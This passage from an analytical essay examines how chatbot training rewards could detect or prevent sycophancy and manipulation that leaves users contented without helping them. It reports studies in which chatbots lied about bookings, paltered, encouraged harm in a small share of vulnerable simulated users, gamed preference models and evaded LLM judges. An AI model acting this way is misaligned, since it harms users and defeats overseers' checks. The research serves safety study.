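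Rating each message instead of each conversation would give a tester more evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) does this and finds sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages and signs of delusion in more than 45% of all messages. Because the study is about delusional spirals, these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. But coding messages in order can show whether a user's claims grew before or after the chatbot endorsed them. To do the same for C, a tester would have to link a year of conversations, which is far more intrusive than rating one anonymously.

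A tester could also use flags to decide which users to invite, with their consent, to answer the questions about ratings, beliefs and standards. With the invented figures above, she would find about one true case for every 12 flagged users who took part, compared with one for nearly every 10,000 users without a flag. If C has no flag, a random sample will probably miss C, so she would do better to invite people who have talked to a chatbot about the same friend for months.

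## Putting the conditions into a training reward

Flags and questionnaires detect induced contentment only after a chatbot has produced it. To prevent it, developers would have to build Sumner's conditions into training. They could use any of the four main designs or combine them.

| Design | What it captures | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a later, informed rating | Satisfaction that rests on a false belief | Somebody has to wait for the consequences or simulate them | Lowered standards |
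| Subtract a penalty if the rating falls after disclosure | The same, with a choice of how heavily to punish deception | Three ratings and a disclosure for every conversation | Lowered standards |
| Block replies that a classifier flags | Obvious lies and flattery, before the user reads them | Some harmless replies | Slow influence through mild replies |
| Train on written principles about influence | Objectionable ways of changing someone's mind | Heavy reliance on a model's judgement | Whether the user ended up better off |

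### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates advice immediately is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the adviser's words affect that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on immediate ratings therefore teaches chatbots to make people too optimistic. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this outcome before rating the advice.

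Let *s* be the state of the world when the conversation ends, *z* the user's state of mind, and *θ* the user's preferences. *EU*(*s*, *z*; *θ*) is the utility the user can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. It depends on *z* because people act on what they believe. Liang and colleagues average this quantity in two ways:

- The foresight value weights each possible state *s* by how likely the user thinks it is.
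- The hindsight value weights each state by how likely a world model thinks it is. A world model predicts what is true and what will happen.

If the chatbot's lie convinces B completely, the foresight value equals the value of a life in which the friend has forgiven B. The hindsight value uses the world model's probabilities instead. B's state of mind still affects the hindsight value, because B thinks all is well and so never apologises.

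Ratings are more accurate when the rater sees further ahead. Suppose the rater sees *N* steps of consequences, each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, and rewards within a step differ by at most *d*. Liang and colleagues prove that a comparison between two chatbots is wrong by at most *γ*^(*N*+1) × *d* / (1 − *γ*). With *γ* = 0.9 and *d* = 1, the largest possible difference between two chatbots is 10 points. For an immediate rating (*N* = 0), the bound is 9 points, which guarantees almost nothing. It falls to about 1.1 points after 20 steps and less than 0.05 after 50.

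### The shopping experiment

The main test was a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose from three products or buy nothing. The chatbot sees a table of prices and eight features for each product. The customer cannot see the table and has to ask. Liang and colleagues define the customer's true utility as follows:

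- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product with that feature, divided by the price the customer paid

Someone who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was on sale for $1,000 scores 0.8.

The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, raters and outcomes, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The raters made some comparisons straight after the customer's decision, some after learning a limited amount about the outcome ("partial hindsight"), and some after learning everything ("oracle hindsight").

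As training on immediate ratings continued, ratings rose and true utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended with an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since utility can't go below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. In one example, this chatbot falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution. The version trained with partial hindsight correctly said that none of the three televisions had it.

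With partial hindsight, the average rating was 0.41 and utility rose to 0.18. This is a large improvement but only a little better than buying nothing, which scores 0, although 0 is the best possible score when no product is suitable. With full hindsight, ratings and utility aligned. Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same contrast between immediate and hindsight training.

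Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up content, where higher is better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, changed less, from 0.685 before training to 0.700 with immediate ratings and 0.667 with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people, assigning half to each. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, made their choice, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these decisions to calculate the regret rate.

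| Ratings used in training | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot. However, participants did not need an 8K television, and nobody had to live with a bad purchase.

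### Why lying stops paying

Suppose the world model gives a 20% chance that the friend has forgiven B, and B would rate life 8 if so and 5 if not. With immediate ratings, the lie gets a reward of 8. With simulated hindsight, its average reward is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.6, the same as for saying nothing. If honest advice leads B to apologise, raising the chance of forgiveness to 50%, its average reward is 6.5.

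The world model does not have to be right for this to work. If it overestimates the chance of forgiveness at 40%, the lie and silence both earn 6.2, so the chatbot still gains nothing by lying. But the chatbot's claims must not affect the simulated facts, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. When they used the chatbot's own, less accurate model to simulate outcomes, utility was 0.12, still far better than −0.71.

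But in this example the lie earns the same reward as silence. Rating in hindsight removes the reward for lying and penalizes a lie only if it leads to a worse decision or the rater resents it. Most lies about a television's features can lead to a bad purchase, but B might do exactly the same things with or without the lie. The method may therefore look more effective in the shop than it would be in conversations about friends. A friend's reaction is also much harder to simulate than a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complicated situations would need simulations that adapt to the user and the context.

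Simulated outcomes address only the information condition. The foresight and hindsight values use the same preferences, *θ*, and in the human study the researchers told participants what to want. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals change over months of use, which undermines training methods that treat preferences as fixed. If C gives the hindsight rating in December, C will apply December's standards and answer 8. A simulated rater with C's January standards would answer 5, but rating by earlier standards would also penalise the chatbot that helped G come to terms with an incurable injury.

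### What the four conversations would earn

To compare the first two designs, let *S*₀ be the rating before the conversation, *S*₁ the immediate rating and *S*₂ the rating after disclosure. The first design pays *S*₂ − *S*₀. The second pays the immediate gain minus a penalty:

(*S*₁ − *S*₀) − *λ* × max(0, *S*₁ − *S*₂)

The developer chooses *λ*, the size of the penalty for each point the rating falls.

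| User | *S*₀, *S*₁, *S*₂ | Immediate gain | First design | Second design, *λ* = 1 | Second design, *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 8, 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5, 8, 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| C | 5, 8, 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5, 8, 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both designs deal with B. When *λ* = 1, the penalty cancels what the lie gained, so the lie earns the same as a conversation that changed nothing. A developer who thinks comfort based on a lie has some value, as the hospital visit suggests, could set *λ* at 0.5 and leave B's conversation with 1.5 points. Setting *λ* at 2 makes the lie earn less than saying nothing.

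A large penalty can also discourage honest hope. Suppose a job applicant rates life 5, has a three-in-four chance of getting the job, and will answer 8 with it and 4 without it. Nothing the chatbot says can affect the result, and the second rating comes after the result is known. The average rewards are:

| What the chatbot says | Immediate rating | First design | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 2 | *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
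| "You won't get it" | 4 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "You have a three-in-four chance" | 7 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| "You'll get it" | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

Under the second design, raising someone's hopes further increases the expected reward as long as the chance of a later fall is below 1/*λ*. A low penalty therefore trains the chatbot to promise the job and a high one trains it to predict rejection, so the honest answer never earns the highest reward in this example. The first design seems better because it ignores the immediate rating and gives all three answers the same reward, but the developer would need something else to reward honesty when nothing depends on the answer.

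Neither design detects what happened to C. The conversation that taught C to expect little from friends gets three points, the same as the one that helped A repair a friendship, and no choice of *λ* changes this because C's rating doesn't fall. Subtracting C's re-rating of the earlier week would remove the three points, but it would also remove D's.

### Blocking flagged replies

A classifier can stop a lie before anyone believes it, whereas the first two designs need a real or simulated user to react. Developers can give flagged replies a low reward during training or withhold them from users afterwards.

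During training, blocking a reply without a penalty may not be enough to discourage lying. Suppose a lie earns three points if it gets through, and the classifier catches nine lies in ten. If blocked replies earn nothing, lying still earns 0.3 points on average, which is more than an honest reply that leaves the rating unchanged. A penalty of more than a third of a point for each blocked reply would make the average reward for lying negative, at least until the chatbot learned which lies the classifier misses.

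The developer also has to decide how much distortion to allow. On Anthropic's scale of distorted beliefs, sycophancy falls between accurate information and outright invention. Blocking only severe distortion would stop the lie to B but allow the mild agreement that changed C's standards. Blocking mild distortion too would stop much ordinary kindness, and false alarms would make this worse.

A single reply often does not contain enough information for the classifier to judge. Anthropic distinguishes someone who asks "should I send this now?" from someone who hands over every decision, but "yes, send it" could be the reply to either. The classifier would need to see the user's other conversations, which raises privacy problems.

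Even then, there may be better responses than refusing to answer. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing certainty based on weak evidence. The chatbot could then slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. In June, C's chatbot could have mentioned that it had taken C's side in every quarrel so far, and asked whether C wanted to hear how the friend might see things. C could have said no, but would still have known that there was another side.

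### Training on written principles

Developers can also write down how a chatbot may influence people and train the chatbot on that text. In constitutional AI, a method associated with Anthropic, a language model judges and revises replies using written principles. Its judgements are then used to train a preference model. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce training examples and to rank replies.

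A principle can apply to how the chatbot changed C's mind, whatever rating C gives afterwards. For example, a developer could write that before taking sides in a quarrel, a chatbot should ask what the other person would say. The constitution's rule on deception, which resembles the disclosure test, already works this way.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, though, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It says that judgement adapts better to new situations "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". An outsider can easily check whether a chatbot asked about the friend's side of the story, but not whether it showed good judgement about C.

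OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage close to Sumner's view. In it, OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody really wants. The model should consider "how the user might respond to relevant information", but should not treat its prediction "as a decision the user has already made".

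The advice about relevant information is close to the survival version of the information condition, and the warning about predictions protects the subject's sovereignty. If the model predicts that C will regret dropping the friend, it can say so and let C decide. Hindsight simulation, which trains on predicted verdicts as if users had given them, is compatible with this warning as long as the predictions only influence what the chatbot tells people and it does not act on them without asking.

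OpenAI's wording on autonomy has also moved closer to Sumner's second condition. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI aimed to maximise users' "autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool". C had plenty of that kind of autonomy. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI asks models in the new version to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A year of one-sided agreement does not strengthen that ability, even in someone who enjoys it.

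How much these documents achieve depends on the training. Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its constitution's ideals. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. One of the Spec's examples is a user who might regret sending an angry email. A better test would be H, who no longer wants the operation that would restore the use of a hand.

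The people or models that rank replies also tend to see one reply at a time. Denton and colleagues note that constitutional methods rely less on human preferences but still generally judge outputs in isolation, so they can miss effects that build up over months. For example, the chatbot's remark in March that C didn't always have to be the one to call would probably have passed any reasonable principle.

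### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The ordinary mode could stay as it is, since training on immediate preferences works well enough for tasks like coding and summarising.

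The paper describes three training signals, from cheapest to most expensive. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes. This signal is the most likely of the three to help C, because C's chatbot would have scored badly on it from the start.

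The second signal comes from a model that predicts a conversation's outcome from the turns so far. A developer can reward each turn for the change in this prediction. If the predicted final rating goes from 5 to 6, then to 5.5 after some unwelcome news, and then to 8, the turns earn 1, −0.5 and 2.5 points. The total is 3 points, the same as the overall rise, so an uncomfortable turn doesn't lower the total if the prediction later recovers. As Anderson and colleagues point out, this method shows which turns deserve credit but does not determine the goal. If the goal is a high final rating, the method would also help the chatbot learn more efficiently how to lower C's standards.

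The signal that takes the most resources to collect compares whole conversations by their later results and favours those that leave people with less regret or greater clarity. It requires follow-ups days or weeks later. Anderson and colleagues would use these for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. C's lack of regret would count in the chatbot's favour.

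The paper proposes these ideas but does not train a model on them. Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose turning long-term measures into rewards or limits for training. In November 2026, Denton and colleagues wrote that evidence about long-term psychological and social effects had not yet been systematically translated into training objectives. The hindsight experiment did train on later outcomes, but these were the simulated results of a purchase, which may not reflect how well the customer's life goes over a year.

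One objection to training on later outcomes is that the data would be noisy and the follow-ups intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult and call for collecting minimal data from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also affect people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects. Another objection is that product features, such as a button for choosing a coach, would make new training unnecessary. They answer that such features would constantly have to counteract a model trained to win immediate approval.

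The most serious objection is paternalism. A developer who trains for wellbeing has to decide what counts as wellbeing, and may then push users towards it. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode and could leave it. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals and the evidence, and the user could overrule it. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people. They want audits of those too.

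Their reply is strongest when someone chooses the mode. Choosing a coach, like answering the questions for the two violinists before the conversations begin, records what sort of influence a person wants before it starts. The reply is weaker after a year, because C might choose a coach in January and by December be using standards the coach helped to form when deciding whether to overrule it. The provider could show C what C asked for in January, which would at least let C see what had changed. Many people like C might never choose a coach, because they like being agreed with.

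Opting in also does not ensure that the chatbot learns from the user's own reactions. Suppose developers train a single preference model on thousands of people's hindsight ratings, and most of these people, like B, would be devastated by a fake reconciliation. The model will give that lie a low score for every user, including E, who would not mind. This does little harm, since there are other reasons for a chatbot not to lie. It matters more if most raters want close friends and the chatbot learns to push company on a contented hermit. A reward based on pooled ratings can respect the subject's sovereignty only if the preference model also takes into account what the particular user values. The developer could ask users about their values at the start, as a tester does before a disclosure.

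## How a model could earn the reward without helping

All four training designs reward a chatbot for doing well on some version of the authenticity test. The test relies on signs that usually accompany real help, such as a rating that doesn't drop after disclosure. Even if the test is accurate at first, training on it can make it less so, because training makes any reply that produces these signs more common, whether or not it helps. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

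Meta's heart predictor is an example. Its scores closely tracked hearts from live users across ten versions of the chatbot, but the team had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts. In the predictor's training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one as a conversation ends. When Han and colleagues put the most weight on the predictor in training, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users did give more hearts, so the predictor still predicted hearts, but a heart had become a weaker sign of a good conversation.

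Another weakness of the authenticity test is that the chatbot has been talking to the person who gives the rating, so it can raise its score by changing how that person judges. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours any reply that raises later ratings.

### Four routes to a high score

If a developer rewards the rise in ratings that remains after disclosure, the chatbot earns as much reward by lowering C's standards as by helping A. After enough training on this reward, it might lower people's expectations whenever a problem looks hard to solve, since that is quicker than mending a friendship. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that seems to serve a user's wishes gradually shifts them towards its own objectives.

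An evaluator who looked only at ratings and transcripts would see gains that persist after disclosure, few false claims and little regret. But if users rate the imaginary life without close friends higher each month, and similar people who don't use the chatbot do not, the chatbot is probably changing users' standards.

A chatbot can also influence which facts seem relevant. Before any disclosure, it might tell B that only fussy people ask whether a comforting thought is true. B would then hear that the friend is still angry, shrug as E did, and stay at 8. The chatbot might also palter, which means mentioning only the facts that help. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that mentions an investment fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks.

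The team found that training the simulated shop's chatbots on immediate ratings increased paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, more than any other kind of misleading talk they measured. Training also made paltering more harmful. Replies containing it were associated with a loss of 0.49 points of customer utility before training and 0.89 afterwards, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. An evaluator who checked only whether each statement was true would have missed the most damaging habit. It would be better to compare the facts the chatbot had with the facts it passed on, and to check whether users now dismiss things they said mattered before the conversation.

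The average can also rise because the mix of users changes. Suppose half of 100 users gain three points and half gain nothing, for an average of 1.5. If 40 of those who gained nothing stop answering, the average among the remaining 60 is 2.5, though nobody is better off. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found in a mathematical model that minimising average error can shrink some groups' share of the users over time, because people leave a system that serves them badly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) raised a similar worry about recommender systems, which can predict clicks better if they end up with more predictable users. An evaluator would see higher ratings from fewer people, so she should follow up with everyone who started, including those who quit.

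The same reward also favours gains that do not last. A's repaired friendship earns the chatbot three points once, while someone who goes from 5 to 8 every evening and wakes up at 5 again earns it three points a day. Measuring every gain from the user's rating before their first conversation would remove this incentive.

When a model supplies the reward, training favours replies that the model scores highly. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a counselling chatbot on the scores of a preference model fitted to clinical psychologists' judgements. Those scores kept rising over 200 training steps, but the chatbot's score on a separate benchmark of mental health conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One "Okay" is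 harmless, but an evaluator should suspect that the chatbot is exploiting quirks in the preference model's scoring when most replies open that way and the two scores diverge.

If the reward comes from written principles, the phrase that spreads through the model's responses could be an admirable one. A chatbot trained to ask for the friend's side of a quarrel might ask every time and then agree with the user whatever the answer. A judge model that checks for the question would give this a high score. An evaluator could catch the problem by running the conversation twice, with different answers to the question, to see whether the advice changes.

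### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave ratings that stood in for a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. They used four settings:

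- In therapy-like talks, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and rated the chatbot higher if they did it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
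- Users with political questions rewarded agreement. The chatbot learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give everyone else appropriate advice. At that rate, a random check of 50 conversations would have about a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

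Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. When 2% of users were vulnerable, even a chatbot trained without the safety examples showed no difference from the original model on those tests.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked the chatbot to reason in writing before replying, it almost always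 justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers concede that one of the settings was unrealistic. They also chose what these users would reward, so the results don't measure how often real people reward such things. The experiment does show that a safety-trained model can quickly start behaving badly towards a small minority of users while its averages look fine. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from this training.

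OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder example involving real users. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs up and down to the training reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model did well in standard tests and in trials with a small number of users, though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later, after finding that it flattered people, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

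Baldo and colleagues have since tested other remedies. Training over several turns of conversation did not stop their counselling chatbot from exploiting the preference model, and neither did retraining the preference model on the bad habits they had found. Adding new penalties during training worked better. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 replies, looked for undesirable patterns that the preference model seemed to reward, and could add a penalty for one of them. The chatbot's final score on the outside benchmark was 3.80 with penalties and 3.37 without. This method suits habits that are visible in the replies. The model writing the penalties might detect that a chatbot always takes the user's side, but the replies would not show that C no longer wants to call the friend.

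### Which version of the person should judge

Even a perfect record of what people want doesn't solve the problem if the chatbot can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single function *R* scores every step. The paper instead uses a family of functions *R*_θ, where *θ* is the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each action can change both the world and *θ*. The same action may therefore score well with one version of the person and badly with another, and there may be no behaviour that all versions consider best.

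Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores them at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's view at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have this kind of objective.

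Alternatively, the earlier self could judge everything. January's C would score December's conversations, so the chatbot would gain nothing by winning over December's C. But people would then be stuck with their old views. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them.

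Judging by the earlier self does not even guarantee that the chatbot will leave people's preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then hates and keep him in it.

The later self knows more, and people's judgement often improves with time. But if only the later self's judgement counts, a chatbot can do anything to people as long as they approve afterwards, and Bognar's indoctrination paradox means the most thorough influence wins the most approval. Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human feedback is closest to this option, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them.

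A third candidate is the person someone would have become without the system. This person can still grow up, change jobs and lose interest in old friends, but without the chatbot's influence. Nobody can interview them, though, and it is unclear what "without the system" means for someone who has talked to chatbots since school. Their preferences could also justify pushing someone into a miserable life, since the would-be poet still wants to write if the assistant leaves him alone. And if learning or therapy would have improved someone's outlook, the self who never had it is a poor judge of that change.

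A stricter rule would forbid the chatbot from changing how people's preferences develop at all. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only behaviour this allows is doing nothing. It would rule out a good tutor who gives a bored student a taste for mathematics, and a therapist who helps someone stop wanting to punish themselves. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, often with good reason, and that even asking people what they want can affect the answer. They propose that developers govern how preferences change, aiming for changes that people endorse on reflection and that rest on good information. Someone must then decide which changes are improvements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when people's moral choices shift over time, developers need to know why a preference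 changed before deciding whether to follow it.

Carroll and colleagues propose letting a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as the system doing nothing. The comparison with doing nothing is useful for the two violinists. By G's old standards, life without the violin is just as bad whether or not the chatbot helps, so the help does no harm, unless the old G valued the grief itself. Helping H accept the loss is worse than silence by H's old standards, because it makes H less likely to look for the operation.

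| Who judges, compared with no chatbot | C's new view of friends | G's acceptance | H's resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Worse | No worse | Worse |
| Later self | Better | Better | Better |
| Self without the system | Probably worse | Depends on how G would have coped | Depends on whether H would have found the operation |
| All of them | Not allowed | Probably allowed | Not allowed |

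But any one version of the person can veto the action. A could have become someone who finds all apologies humiliating, and that version would forbid the advice that saved the friendship. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that often only inaction would pass. A developer could limit the vote to the person before and after the conversations, which would allow A's apology and still prevent what happened to C. But the earlier self could then veto changes that a wiser later self would be grateful for, as in Charlie's case.

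Sumner would choose the informed and autonomous self. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this privileges one version of the person, which is reasonable if the developer can identify that version. The best available evidence is still what people say at the start about the kinds of influence they would accept, as C did in January.

### Safeguards

An unexposed comparison group is the most direct way to test whether a chatbot is changing users' standards, but averages can hide targeting of a small group. If 2% of users come to rate the friendless life four points higher, the average for all users rises by only 0.08 points. The evaluator should also count how many people changed a great deal, and look separately at those who seemed lonely or dependent at the start. A comparable unexposed group will be harder to recruit as chatbots spread, because people who avoid them will be less typical. The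 comparison also cannot show whether a change was legitimate, since good therapy would make users differ from the unexposed group too.

Breaks before the rating let a pleasant mood fade and give people time to learn the truth, but they help less against lasting influence. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that manipulative replies still had effects after a week, and that people recovered more slowly after repeated exposure.

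Delaying the rating also changes which chatbot behavior training rewards. Carroll and colleagues point out that training a system over a short period does not discourage clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but loses trust later. A longer period takes that loss into account, but it also rewards slow influence, as with Bob, whose conversion increases the reward only from the third step. For the same reason, rating after six months gives a chatbot more time to gain from lowering C's standards.

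Auditors who play no part in training have fewer reasons to overlook a problem, and the chatbot has had no direct practice at pleasing them. This separation gives less protection than expected if the auditor is another language model. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model trained against one judge learned to evade it, and three judges kept out of training lost almost as much accuracy as the first. Auditors need different evidence, such as interviews with users and ratings from a comparison group, and the power to stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something wrong, and the company has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the numbers look good.

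The last safeguard is to keep the authenticity test out of training and use it only on finished chatbots. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains the advantage with an example. Suppose one training method in ten produces a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If a developer tests finished models and discards those that fail, half of the remaining models will be good, because 9% of all models are good and pass (0.1 × 0.9) and another 9% are bad and pass (0.9 × 0.1). If the developer trains on the test instead, and small changes are enough to get a bad model through, nearly every model will pass and only about 10% will be good.

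Discarding models is expensive. In this example only 18% pass, so the developer would need to train five or six on average to get one that passes. The post also concedes that the method achieves little when good models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are good and good ones are only twice as likely to pass, about 2% of those that pass will be good. Commenters add that the methods may all fail for the same reason, in which case trying another won't help. And a developer who studies each failure and adjusts the next attempt is slowly training on the test.

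A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training objectives already contain many rough indicators of good behaviour, and that some are better used in training and others held back from it. The authenticity test divides fairly naturally this way. Whether the friend has forgiven B does not depend on what the chatbot says about it, so a developer can penalise false claims and misleading omissions during training with less risk, provided the facts come from somewhere other than the chatbot. But the chatbot can change C's standards, so questions about the friendless life, and about whether C would have accepted this kind of influence, should be held back from training. The developer should also set a limit in advance on how many times it may try again after a failure on these questions.
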